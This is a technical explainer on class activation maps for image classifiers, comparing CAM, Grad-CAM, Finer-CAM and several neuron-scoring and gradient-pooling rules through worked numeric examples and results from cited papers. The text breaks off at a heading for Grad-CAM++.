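# Pooling importance scores into channel weights for class-specific heatmaps in image classifiers

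## Feature maps, class scores and the original class activation map

A class activation map is a heatmap over an image that shows which regions raised an image classifier's score for a particular class, such as "dog". The classifier is a convolutional neural network, which turns the image into a stack of small grids of numbers and computes its class scores from them. To make the heatmap, one multiplies each grid by a chosen weight, adds the grids together and stretches the result over the image. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first of these maps, usually known as CAM. Many later methods combine the grids in the same way but choose the weights differently.

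People want such maps for finding objects and for checking what a classifier relies on. If a training set has only labels ("this picture shows a hen") and no boxes drawn around the hens, a heatmap for "hen" gives a rough box without extra labelling. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, cite models that relied on copyright watermarks to predict horses and on metal tokens to predict pneumonia. They note that researchers now use heatmaps to inspect hospitals' imaging models, among others. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, add that users of a good model need a way to decide how far to trust it. The two uses can require different maps, because a map that covers the horse is good for finding it but misleading for checking the classifier if a watermark drove the score.

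### From an image to feature maps

A colour photograph enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers made up of neurons. Each neuron combines its inputs into a single number, its activation, using weights adjusted during training. In a fully connected layer, every neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer, so the number of weights grows quickly with image size. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calculates that a fully connected layer from a one-megapixel image to a grid of the same size would need 10^12 weights.

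A convolutional layer gets by with far fewer. It has a small grid of weights, called a filter or kernel, which slides across the image. At each position the layer multiplies the filter's weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. The example in *Dive into Deep Learning* has a 3×3 input with the numbers 0 to 8 in reading order, and a 2×2 filter with the weights 0, 1, 2 and 3. In the upper left corner the result is

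$$0\times0 + 1\times1 + 3\times2 + 4\times3 = 19,$$

and the three other positions give 25, 37 and 43. The output is therefore a 2×2 grid. A real layer also adds a constant, the bias, and usually follows this with a ReLU ("rectified linear unit"), a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone.

The output grid is a feature map, or channel, and each of its cells is a neuron. *Introduction to deep learning* (2020) describes each neuron as receiving its inputs from a small neighbourhood of the previous layer, where the filter's size determines the neighbourhood's size. All the neurons in a feature map use the same filter, so they respond to the same pattern, each at its own location. If the pattern moves to the right in the image, the high activations move to the right in the map, at least away from the borders. A feature map can therefore show where something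 is in the image.

Each filter picks up only one kind of pattern, so a layer has many filters and produces one channel per filter. The chapter *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions* in the online edition of Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a layer of 3×3 filters that turns a colour image into 64 feature maps with only 1,792 parameters, however large the image is. Below, $A^k$ is the feature map of channel $k$, and $A^k_{ij}$ is the activation of its neuron at row $i$ and column $j$.

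Networks stack these layers, and each filter in a deeper layer runs over all the channels of the layer below. A neuron's receptive field is everything earlier in the network that can affect its activation, and it grows with depth. In the 3×3 example, applying a second 2×2 filter to the output would produce one neuron whose receptive field is all nine input numbers. Deeper layers also usually have more feature maps, on coarser grids. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, ends its convolutional part with 2,048 feature maps of 7×7 cells, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023).

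### From feature maps to a class score

All the layers after the convolutional layer chosen for explanation form the head, which turns that layer's feature maps into one class score, or logit, per class. The score for class $c$ is written $y^c$. A ResNet-50 for the usual version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 class scores, one for each category.

Scores can be any size and can be negative. A last step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities:

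$$P^c = \frac{\exp(y^c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(y^{c'})}$$

With only two classes and scores of 3 and 1, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. CAM explains the score before this step.

The gradient of a class score with respect to a neuron, $\partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$, is the rate at which the score rises as that neuron's activation rises, with the other activations in the layer fixed. If the head is linear, meaning that it multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds the results, the gradient is that weight and is the same for every image. If the head contains ReLUs, the gradient can differ between images and describes only the effect of small changes around the current activations. Standard software computes the gradients for all the neurons in a single backward pass through the head.

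### The class activation map

Convolutional classifiers used to end in fully connected layers, which are prone to overfitting. To reduce overfitting, *Network In Network* (2013) proposed replacing them with global average pooling, which takes the mean of each feature map and feeds these means directly into the softmax. Each feature map then corresponds to one category, so one can also view it as a map of confidence in that category.

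Zhou and colleagues worked with a looser arrangement, in which a linear layer sits between the means and the softmax. A channel no longer has to belong to one class. Each class $c$ has a weight $w_k^c$ for every channel $k$, and its score is

$$y^c = \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij},$$

where $Z$ is the number of cells in a feature map. This is a sum over channels of a sum over cells, and the two sums can change places:

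$$y^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \Big( \sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij} \Big).$$

The expression in brackets has one value per cell, so it forms a map, $\sum_k w_k^c A^k$, called the class activation map. Its mean is exactly the class score.

A case small enough to check by hand, the two-channel example, has two feature maps of 2×2 cells:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

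Channel 1 responds strongly in one place and channel 2 responds weakly everywhere. Both have a mean of 1. Suppose the weights for the class of interest are $w = (2, 1)$. The score is then $y = 2\times1 + 1\times1 = 3$, and the map is

$$2A^1 + 1A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose mean is 12/4 = 3. The top left cell supplies 9 of the 12 units in the sum, or three quarters of the score. The head itself is indifferent to location here: if the 4 in channel 1 moved to another corner, the score would still be 3, and the 9 in the map would move with it.

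The original formulation differs from the one above in two details. Zhou and colleagues call the pooled value an average but write it as a plain sum, so in their equations the cells of the map add up to the score. The difference is a constant factor of $Z$, which does not affect the relative brightness of the cells. They also set the bias of the linear layer to zero, reasoning that it has little or no effect on classification performance. With a bias $b$, the mean of the map would be $y^c - b$, because the bias is not tied to any location.

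Draelos and Carin show that under global average pooling, the gradient for every neuron in channel $k$ is $w_k^c / Z$. In the two-channel example, this is 2/4 = 0.5 for each neuron in channel 1 and 1/4 = 0.25 for each neuron in channel 2. So for this architecture, the final heatmap looks the same whether the weights are taken from the linear layer or computed from gradients.

Mucsányi and colleagues describe a variant that I think makes the idea easiest to see.

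The linear layer can be applied in every cell before averaging. Each cell then has a score for each class, and the network's score for a class is the mean of its cell scores. The predictions stay the same, and the map for every class is available as an intermediate result. For ResNet-50, this gives 1,000 maps of 7×7 cells.

The map's meaning for the photograph is less certain than the algebra. Zhou and colleagues expect each channel to mark the presence of some visual pattern, so that the weighted sum shows where the patterns that count towards a class occur. They then enlarge the map to the size of the image. But the equation holds for cells of the last convolutional layer, and a cell's receptive field is usually much larger than the patch of image beneath it. Mucsányi and colleagues call the step from cells to pixels "a huge leap of trust", but they also say that it works fairly well in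 practice and that the cases where the map misses the responsible pixels altogether are rather artificial.

### Networks without the right head

CAM requires a single weight for each channel and class, applied equally at every cell. The heads of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 have such weights. AlexNet and VGGnet have several fully connected layers with ReLUs between them, so no single number in those layers is the weight of channel $k$ for class $c$.

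Zhou and colleagues therefore replaced the fully connected layers with a convolutional layer with 1,024 channels, a pooling layer and a linear layer with a softmax, then fine-tuned the networks on 1.3 million ImageNet images. They also removed some later layers to get a finer map. They altered GoogLeNet for this reason, increasing its grid from 7×7 to 14×14. The table gives the networks' classification errors on the validation images, in per cent. Top-5 error counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

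| Network | Top-1, original | Top-1, rebuilt | Top-5, original | Top-5, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGnet | 31.2 | 33.4 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.9 | 35.0 | 11.3 | 13.2 |
| AlexNet | 42.6 | 51.1 | 19.5 | 26.3 |
| AlexNet, two extra convolutional layers | 42.6 | 44.9 | 19.5 | 20.9 |

The paper reports an accuracy drop of 1–2% in most cases, which fits the top-5 figures better than the top-1 figures. A worse problem for an auditor is that the heatmap explains the rebuilt network, while the network already in use may rely on something else.

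The trade-off looks better for localization, where an answer has to get both the class and the box right. The rebuilt GoogLeNet had a top-5 error of 43.0% on the validation images, against 49.3% for the original with its coarser map. On the test images, with some extra rules for choosing boxes, the error fell to 37.1%. Zhou and colleagues compare this with 34.2% for an AlexNet trained with boxes. That comparison is a little flattering, since they also report 26.7% for a GoogLeNet trained with boxes.

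Selvaraju and colleagues wanted heatmaps for networks as they stood, including ones that write captions, where CAM's architecture does not apply at all. Their method, Grad-CAM, averages gradients to obtain the weights. It also supplies the general form into which most of this family fits:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k \Big)$$

Here $\alpha_k^c$ is the channel weight, the number that multiplies every cell of feature map $k$ for class $c$, and the ReLU sets the negative cells of the sum to zero. CAM uses $\alpha_k^c = w_k^c$, originally without the ReLU. The methods differ mainly in how they compute $\alpha$.

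To see why that choice is hard, keep the two feature maps of the two-channel example and replace the head. The new head has no pooling. It is one fully connected layer, linear in every neuron, so each neuron has its own weight:

$$W^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & -6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

These weights are also the gradients. Multiplying each weight by its neuron's activation gives that neuron's contribution to the class score. Channel 1 contributes 2×4 = 8, all from the top left cell, because its weight of −6 multiplies an activation of zero. Channel 2 contributes 1 from each of its two bottom cells, so the score is $y = 8 + 2 = 10$. Channel 2 is also active in the top right cell, but both channels' weights there are zero, so no activation in that cell could change the score.

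Under the pooling head, channel 1 had a single weight of 2. Now it has four weights (2, 0, 0 and −6), so a method that uses one $\alpha_1$ for the whole channel needs a rule for reducing them to one number.

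## Choosing the class score, the layer and the neuron score

Before pooling, a method needs a network output to explain, a layer whose feature maps it will use and a way to score each neuron in them. Grad-CAM uses the logit, the last convolutional layer and the gradient. Each choice has alternatives, and some of them change the heatmap a great deal.

### Logit or probability

Raising every logit by the same amount does not change the softmax probabilities. An explanation of the logit $y^c$ therefore includes all the evidence that raises it, even evidence that raises the logits of rival classes just as much, whereas an explanation of the probability $P^c$ includes only evidence that favours class $c$ over the others.

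The gradients make the difference precise. The logarithm of the softmax is

$$\ln P^c = y^c - \ln \sum_j \exp(y^j).$$

Differentiating with respect to one activation, written $A$ for short, and multiplying by $P^c$ gives

$$\frac{\partial P^c}{\partial A} = P^c\Big(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A} - \sum_j P^j \frac{\partial y^j}{\partial A}\Big).$$

The sum runs over all classes, including $c$ itself. Taking $c$'s own term out of it leads to the form that Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022), call a weighted contrast:

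$$\frac{\partial P^c}{\partial A} = P^c(1-P^c)\Big(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A} - \sum_{s \neq c} \beta_s \frac{\partial y^s}{\partial A}\Big), \qquad \beta_s = \frac{\exp(y^s)}{\sum_{k \neq c}\exp(y^k)}$$

The $\beta_s$ add up to 1, so the bracket is the gradient for $c$ minus a weighted average of the rivals' gradients, with the most weight on the strongest rivals.

The factor in front, $P^c(1-P^c)$, shrinks towards zero as the network becomes certain for or against $c$. It is the same for every neuron, so it only scales the whole map, and dividing the map by its highest value removes it. But in 32-bit arithmetic, a probability within about 3×10⁻⁸ of 1 rounds to exactly 1, which happens once a class's logit exceeds those of its rivals by roughly 17. The computed value of $1-P^c$ is then zero, and rescaling cannot recover the gradient for $c$. Computing the bracketed term directly from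 the logits avoids the problem.

The subtraction of the rivals, on the other hand, survives any rescaling. Take the two-channel example with its fully connected head, where class $c$ has a score of 10, and add a rival class $d$ with the weights

$$V^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad V^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its score is 2×4 + 1×1 = 9, so $c$ has a probability of about 0.73. The table shows the sum of both channels' contributions in each cell.

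| Score explained | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y^c$ | 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| $y^d$ | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| $y^c - y^d$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With only two classes, the bracket is the gradient of $y^c - y^d$. The top left cell supplies 80% of the logit but has no effect on which class scores higher. A map meant to locate the object should therefore include that cell, while a map meant to explain why the network predicted $c$ rather than $d$ should show only the bottom left one.

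In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) use this to object to logits. Adding the same function of the activations to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged but alters every logit's gradient. Two networks that always output the same probabilities could therefore have very different logit maps. They argue that separate training runs might produce such a pair, but they support this only with algebra and give no trained example.

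Methods differ in whether they use logits or probabilities as the class score. According to Lerma and Lucas, Grad-CAM uses logits, although they found an implementation that uses probabilities. They also report that the implementation of Grad-CAM++, a later variant, passes the logit through an exponential function. Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients over a series of images between a baseline and the photograph, uses probabilities. So does RSI Grad-CAM, which applies similar averaging to feature maps. Wang and Wang point out that PyTorch classifiers usually end at the logits, so people often apply Integrated Gradients to the logit without noting the change. They find this confusion in the popular toolkits Captum and TorchRay.

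Lerma and Lucas recommend probabilities in general but allow that logits may be better for Grad-CAM, because its probability gradients tend to vanish. This exception seems weaker than the rule, since normalisation mostly removes the vanishing factor. Their own test also suggests this. When they used $\ln P^c$, whose gradient lacks the leading $P^c$, the Grad-CAM maps in their example barely changed. The maps did change for RSI Grad-CAM, where the factor varies along the series of images.

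Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, measured how much the choice matters on photographs. They repeated Wang and Wang's experiment with a VGG-16 fine-tuned on CUB-200, which contains pictures of 200 bird species. They used images where the second most probable class had a probability above 0.1. They made Grad-CAM maps without the final ReLU, kept only the regions with positive values (or only those with negative values) and blurred the rest. The figures give the class's average share of the top two classes' combined probability.

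| Class explained | Original image | Positive regions, logit | Positive regions, probability | Negative regions, logit | Negative regions, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Second most probable | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

In the second row, keeping only the regions that the map marks as counting against the runner-up raised the runner-up's share from 0.288 to 0.402 when the map came from the logit, but lowered it to 0.199 when the map came from the probability.

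When the second class had a probability below 0.1, the positive regions of the two maps did almost equally well. The top class's share went from 0.985 to 0.981 with the logit map and to 0.979 with the probability map. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that the many weak competing classes largely cancel one another out in this case. They also note that a probability map should be expected to do better when the measure is probability. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the two maps explain different things than that one of them is superior.

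Selvaraju and colleagues give an extreme example of the difference. They altered a picture of a dog and a cat imperceptibly, so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer" about 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They present this as robustness to adversarial noise, which is right if the goal is to locate the dog. But a map of the boxer logit doesn't show why VGG-16 predicted "airliner", which anyone investigating the mistake needs to know.

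### Contrasting a class with similar ones

In a probability map, the softmax determines how much each rival class counts, but one can also choose the rival by hand. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, explained the difference between a VGG16's outputs for "sports car" and "convertible". In most of their images, the most influential feature map highlighted the top of the car, where a person would also look. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) incorporated a contrast between the predicted class and another class into Grad-CAM's channel weights.

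Subtracting the average of all the other classes is less useful. Eriksson and colleagues found that it gave almost the same maps as the plain logit, because each of those classes then gets a tiny weight.

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, use a few similar classes instead. They replace the score $y^c$ with $y^c - \gamma y^d$, where $d$ is a similar class and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the comparison. Gradients of a difference are differences of gradients, so for Grad-CAM the channel weights become

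$$\alpha_k^{c,d} = \alpha_k^c - \gamma\,\alpha_k^d.$$

By default $\gamma$ is 0.6, and the method averages the weighted sums for the three most similar classes before applying the ReLU. Subtracting finished heatmaps is not equivalent, because the ReLU has already removed their negative values. Zhang and colleagues tried this subtraction and got noisy maps.

With $\gamma = 0.6$, the score equals $0.4\,y^c + 0.6\,(y^c - y^d)$, so Finer-CAM mixes the plain logit with the full contrast. In the two-channel example, the contributions become 3.2 in the top left cell, 1 in the bottom left and 0.4 in the bottom right. The top left cell's share falls from 80% to about 70%, whereas the full contrast would reduce it to zero. This setting is a reasonable compromise if the user wants to see both the bird and the mark that identifies it, but the heatmap doesn't show only distinguishing features.

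To test the method, Zhang and colleagues trained linear classifiers on top of two existing image models, CLIP and DINOv2. Both are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other. The patch grid takes the place of a convolutional network's feature maps. The measure is the fall in the target class's probability minus the fall in the most similar class's, after masking the 5% of pixels with the highest values.

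| Dataset | CLIP, Grad-CAM | CLIP, Finer-CAM | DINOv2, Grad-CAM | DINOv2, Finer-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds-525 | 0.174 | 0.192 | 0.041 | 0.049 |
| CUB-200 | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.151 |
| Cars | 0.055 | 0.060 | 0.222 | 0.243 |
| Aircraft | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.242 | 0.270 |
| FishVista | 0.177 | 0.193 | 0.206 | 0.224 |

The gains are consistent, at roughly 9% to 22%. However, Zhang and colleagues introduced this measure themselves, and it rewards the contrast that their method computes. On Birds-525 with CLIP, comparing only with the network's second choice scored highest, at 0.198, and they acknowledge that this optimises the measure directly. Comparing only with the fourth choice scored 0.174, no better than Grad-CAM. The two methods hardly differ on an older measure, which tracks only the target's probability as pixels are progressively removed.

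The share of the heatmap inside the box around the object is a more independent check. With CLIP, Finer-CAM raised this share from 0.582 to 0.629 on CUB-200 but only from 0.561 to 0.565 on Cars. Finer-CAM also helps little when the classifier is wrong or when the target class has no close lookalike.

### Which layer to explain

VGG-16 takes images of 224×224 pixels, and its last convolutional layer has 14×14 cells, one for every 16 pixels in each direction. Earlier layers have finer grids, but their neurons respond to simpler patterns, such as edges and textures. The later, fully connected layers have no grid. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore expect the last convolutional layer to offer the best compromise between meaning and location. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021), which introduced the related method LIFT-CAM, describes this choice as the convention.

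Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps to train a network that outlines objects. The network missed the thin frames of bicycles, and they suspect the maps' coarse 14×14 resolution was the cause.

They also tried shallower layers. In AlexNet and VGG-16, the map for "tiger cat" located the cat progressively less well in earlier layers. In a ResNet with 200 layers, the maps still located both the cat and the dog throughout the last group of blocks, which share one grid size. Maps from earlier groups, which have finer grids, failed to do so. ResNets with 18 and 50 layers behaved similarly.

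This evidence is a few pictures judged by eye, and it has more than one possible explanation. Shallow neurons may respond to details that matter to later layers but that no one would recognize as a cat. A shallower layer also has a longer head with more ReLUs, so its gradient is a less reliable guide to the effect of larger changes. A bad-looking map from an early layer may therefore be accurate about that layer, or the method may have failed, and the pictures can't show which.

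Some questions need a shallower layer. Leino and colleagues chose one in the middle of VGG16, and its two most influential units for a sports car corresponded to the wheel and the side of the car. They looked at the units separately and didn't add up the whole layer.

The convention of using the last layer has a weaker basis for vision transformers, because a late patch can contain information from anywhere in the image. Eriksson and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a vision transformer fine-tuned on photographs of food, and most of the maps made no sense. The few good ones came from different layers for different images. Zhang and colleagues' results show that vision transformers can produce usable maps, but a user would have to check the layer rather than assume that the last one works.

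### How to score a neuron

Let $a$ be a neuron's activation and $y$ the score to explain. The simplest neuron score is the gradient, $\partial y/\partial a$. It measures how $y$ responds to a small change in $a$, so it needs no baseline. A neuron that is off can still have a large gradient, like the one with weight −6 in the two-channel example.

Multiplying the gradient by the activation gives $a\,\partial y/\partial a$, which estimates how much the score would fall if the activation dropped to zero. Zero is therefore the implicit baseline. The estimate assumes that the gradient stays constant as the activation falls to zero. This is true for a linear head, but elsewhere the estimate can be far off. For $y = \max(a-1, 0)$ at $a = 1.1$, the score is only 0.1, yet gradient times activation is 1.1. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) warn of this overshoot in *How Important Is a Neuron?*,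 although their example uses an activation just below the threshold, where the gradient is actually zero.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score and shares it out backwards, layer by layer, in proportion to what each neuron contributed. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) showed that, with piecewise linear activations such as the ReLU, LRP reduces to gradient times input and so has the same implied baseline of zero.

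Path-averaged scores drop the assumption of a constant gradient. One picks a baseline image, often a black one, and blends it gradually into the photograph, with $t$ running from 0 to 1. At each step one records the neuron's activation $a(t)$ and its gradient. Two scores follow from these:

$$\text{internal influence} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial a(t)}\,dt, \qquad \text{conductance} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial a(t)}\,\frac{da(t)}{dt}\,dt$$

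Internal influence, from Leino and colleagues, averages the gradient over any chosen set of images. A single image gives the plain gradient, while averaging over a whole class identifies the neurons that matter to that class in general. The set can also be the path from a baseline to the photograph. Conductance, from Dhamdhere and colleagues, also accounts for how much the activation changes at each step along the path. This gives it conservation, meaning that the conductances in a layer add up to the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's.

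Dhamdhere and colleagues defined conductance in terms of individual pixels, which made it slow to compute. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje proved in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) that this definition reduces to the simpler integral above.

Difference-from-reference scores need only the two endpoints, the photograph and a reference input. DeepLIFT, the best-known method of this kind, runs the network once on each. In its simplest version, it replaces the gradient of each nonlinear step with the change in the step's output divided by the change in its input. It then multiplies the resulting factor by the neuron's change in activation. These contributions also add up to the change in the score. But a neuron that is equally active on both inputs gets zero, however much the score depends on it, so the contributions depend on the choice of reference.

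### When the gradient is zero

The scores come apart most clearly when the output has stopped responding to its inputs, which is known as saturation. Suppose a head computes

$$y = \min(1,\ a_1 + a_2)$$

and both activations are 1. Their sum is 2, well past the point where the score stops rising, so a small change to either one leaves $y$ at 1. Both gradients are zero. Yet if both activations were zero, the score would be zero as well, so these two neurons together produce all of it.

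When both activations rise together from 0 to 1, the score increases until each reaches 0.5 and then stays flat. Each neuron's gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, averaging 0.5.

| Neuron score | Baseline | Value for $a_1$ | Value for $a_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | none | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient × activation | zero activation | 0 | 0 |
| Internal influence | here, an image with both activations at zero | 0.5 | 0.5 |
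| Conductance | the same image | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | the same image | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the head builds this function from a ReLU, as $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a_1 - a_2)$, LRP also gives both neurons zero and assigns the whole score to the constant 1. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) says that an advantage of DeepLIFT is that it avoids crediting bias terms in this way. The problem would not arise without biases. Wang and Wang note that LRP, DeepLIFT, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline all give the same scores in a ReLU network without biases.

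Internal influence and conductance agree here only because the activations are equal. With $a_1 = 3$ and $a_2 = 1$, the score stops rising after a quarter of the path. Both neurons then have an internal influence of 0.25, but their conductances are 0.75 and 0.25. Internal influence can also have the wrong sign if a neuron's activation falls along the path from the baseline to the photograph.

Saturation also affects the choice between logit and probability. A softmax flattens near 0 and 1, so a confident network's probability has tiny gradients at the photograph. A path from a baseline to the photograph usually crosses the region where the probability is still changing, which is why Lerma and Lucas are more willing to use probabilities with path-averaged methods.

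It is less clear how often saturation spoils a neuron score in real networks. Dhamdhere and colleagues switched off filters one at a time in a GoogLeNet, using 100 ImageNet images, and compared the fall in the logit with each score summed over the filter's neurons. The correlation with the fall was 0.92 for gradient times activation, 0.79 for conductance, 0.487 for internal influence and 0.07 for the activation alone. They argue that the test favours gradient times activation, because removing one filter at a time resembles taking a gradient. The test also sets activations to zero, which is the baseline for gradient times activation but not for conductance. In a different test, they trained small classifiers on the highest-scoring filters. With five filters, accuracy was 68.9% when the filters were chosen by conductance and 56.9% when they were chosen by gradient times activation. With 20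 filters, the accuracies were closer, at 87.8% and 84.4%.

In a small network for handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues reset the 10% of neurons that differed most from their reference activations and checked how well each method predicted the change in the score. In the second convolutional layer, the average error was about 255 for both conductance and the gradient multiplied by the difference from the reference. It was 146 for DeepLIFT with its default settings, which use a more elaborate rule in the fully connected layers. Conductance took 564 seconds with only ten steps, while DeepLIFT took 15 seconds. The path averaging in conductance therefore did not reduce the error on this network, though they warn against expecting the same elsewhere. They also caution that DeepLIFT can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function in different ways.

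For the linear head of the two-channel example, gradient times activation is enough. With a baseline of zero activations, conductance and DeepLIFT give each neuron the same score, its weight times its activation. Only the scores that leave out the activation differ, and they give −6 to a neuron that is off. Grad-CAM averages the plain gradients into channel weights before multiplying by the activations, so the −6 is included in channel 1's weight.

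## Pooling neuron scores into one weight per channel

### The mean gradient

Grad-CAM uses the mean of a channel's gradients as the channel weight:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

In the two-channel example with its fully connected head, channel 1 has the gradients 2, 0, 0 and −6, so its weight is −4/4 = −1. Channel 2 has the gradients 0, 0, 1 and 1, so its weight is 0.5. The weighted channel sum, before and after the ReLU, is

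$$-1A^1 + 0.5A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} -3.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The top left cell supplies 8 of the score's 10 points but is blank in the finished heatmap. The top right cell cannot affect the score, yet it is as bright as the two bottom cells, which supply the other 2 points. The cause is the weight of −6, which belongs to a neuron that is off.

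Selvaraju and colleagues justify the final ReLU by saying that they want only the cells where more activation would raise the score, and that negative cells probably belong to other classes. By that standard, the top left cell should have stayed, because each extra unit of channel 1's activation there adds 2 points to the score.

The mean gradient instead measures the effect of raising a channel by the same small amount in every cell. If all four activations in channel 1 rise by 0.1, the score changes by 0.1 × (2 − 6) = −0.4. The negative weight is therefore correct for a uniform increase, but it is of little use for judging a channel that is active in one corner.

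Under CAM's pooled linear head the distinction disappears. All of a channel's gradients are then $w_k^c/Z$, so their mean is too, and for the pooling head of the two-channel example the Grad-CAM map is a quarter of the CAM map:

$$0.5A^1 + 0.25A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2.25 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 9 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Selvaraju and colleagues state in their main text that the Grad-CAM and CAM weights are equal. Their appendix includes the constant $1/Z$, which affects only the scale. The cells of the Grad-CAM map add up to the class score, here 3, whereas the cells of the CAM map average to it.

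For other heads, the error depends on how gradients and activations vary together. The map gives channel $k$ a total of $\alpha_k^c \sum A^k_{ij}$, while gradient times activation gives it $\sum A^k_{ij}\,\partial y^c/\partial A^k_{ij}$. The gap between them is

$$\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} - \alpha_k^c\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = Z\,\mathrm{Cov}_k,$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}_k$ is the covariance between gradient and activation across the channel's cells. In channel 1, the activation sits exactly where the gradient is highest, and the gap is 8 − (−4) = 12 points. In channel 2 the activation is constant, so the gap is zero and the mean gradient gets the channel's total right.

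Even then, the total can end up in the wrong cells. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) points out that Grad-CAM can violate the dummy axiom if gradients vary across the map. Under this axiom, a feature with no effect on the output gets no credit. The top right cell is an example of the violation. Changing the pooling rule doesn't fix it, because any non-zero weight for channel 2 gives that cell a non-zero value.

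Selvaraju and colleagues also tried two other ways of pooling the gradients. Averaging their absolute values would give the example weights of 2 and 0.5, and taking the maximum would give 2 and 1. Either rule would make the top left cell the brightest. On ImageNet the choice made little difference to top-1 localization error, which was 59.65% for the mean, 58.19% for absolute values and 59.96% for the maximum. But this test is a weak way to compare pooling rules, because roughly half of those errors are wrong class labels, which no heatmap can correct. Also, as Selvaraju and colleagues point out, most ImageNet images contain only one class, so a map that highlights any object will usually highlight the right one. They thought the maps from absolute gradients looked slightly worse.

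### Keeping only the positive gradients

A small change to Grad-CAM sets the negative gradients to zero before averaging:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big)$$

Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ Is Equivalent to Grad-CAM with Positive Gradients*, use the name Grad-CAM⁺ for the version of Grad-CAM that uses only positive gradients. They found it in some software under the name Grad-CAM, so two packages can produce different "Grad-CAM" heatmaps for the same network and image. The usual justification for ignoring negative gradients is that they mark places where the channel has detected another class, such as a cat when the class of interest is "dog".

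In the example both weights become 2/4 = 0.5, and the map is

$$0.5A^1 + 0.5A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The top left cell is now the brightest, with 62.5% of the total. That is closer to its 80% share of the score, but the rule would have left out the −6 gradient even if its neuron had been active. Suppose that neuron, the bottom right one in channel 1, had an activation of 1 instead of 0. The bottom right cell's contribution would fall from 1 to −5, and the score would fall from 10 to 4. The gradients and both weights would stay the same, so the bottom right cell of the heatmap would get brighter, going from 0.5 to 1.

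This rule also never gives a channel a negative weight. Activations after a ReLU are never negative either, so the weighted sum has no negative cells and the final ReLU changes nothing. A channel that mostly lowers the class score can still brighten the map wherever it is active. Grad-CAM++ also discards negative gradients, and this effect may partly explain why, in a test with people, its maps were poor at showing which of two objects belonged to the chosen class.

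### Grad-CAM++

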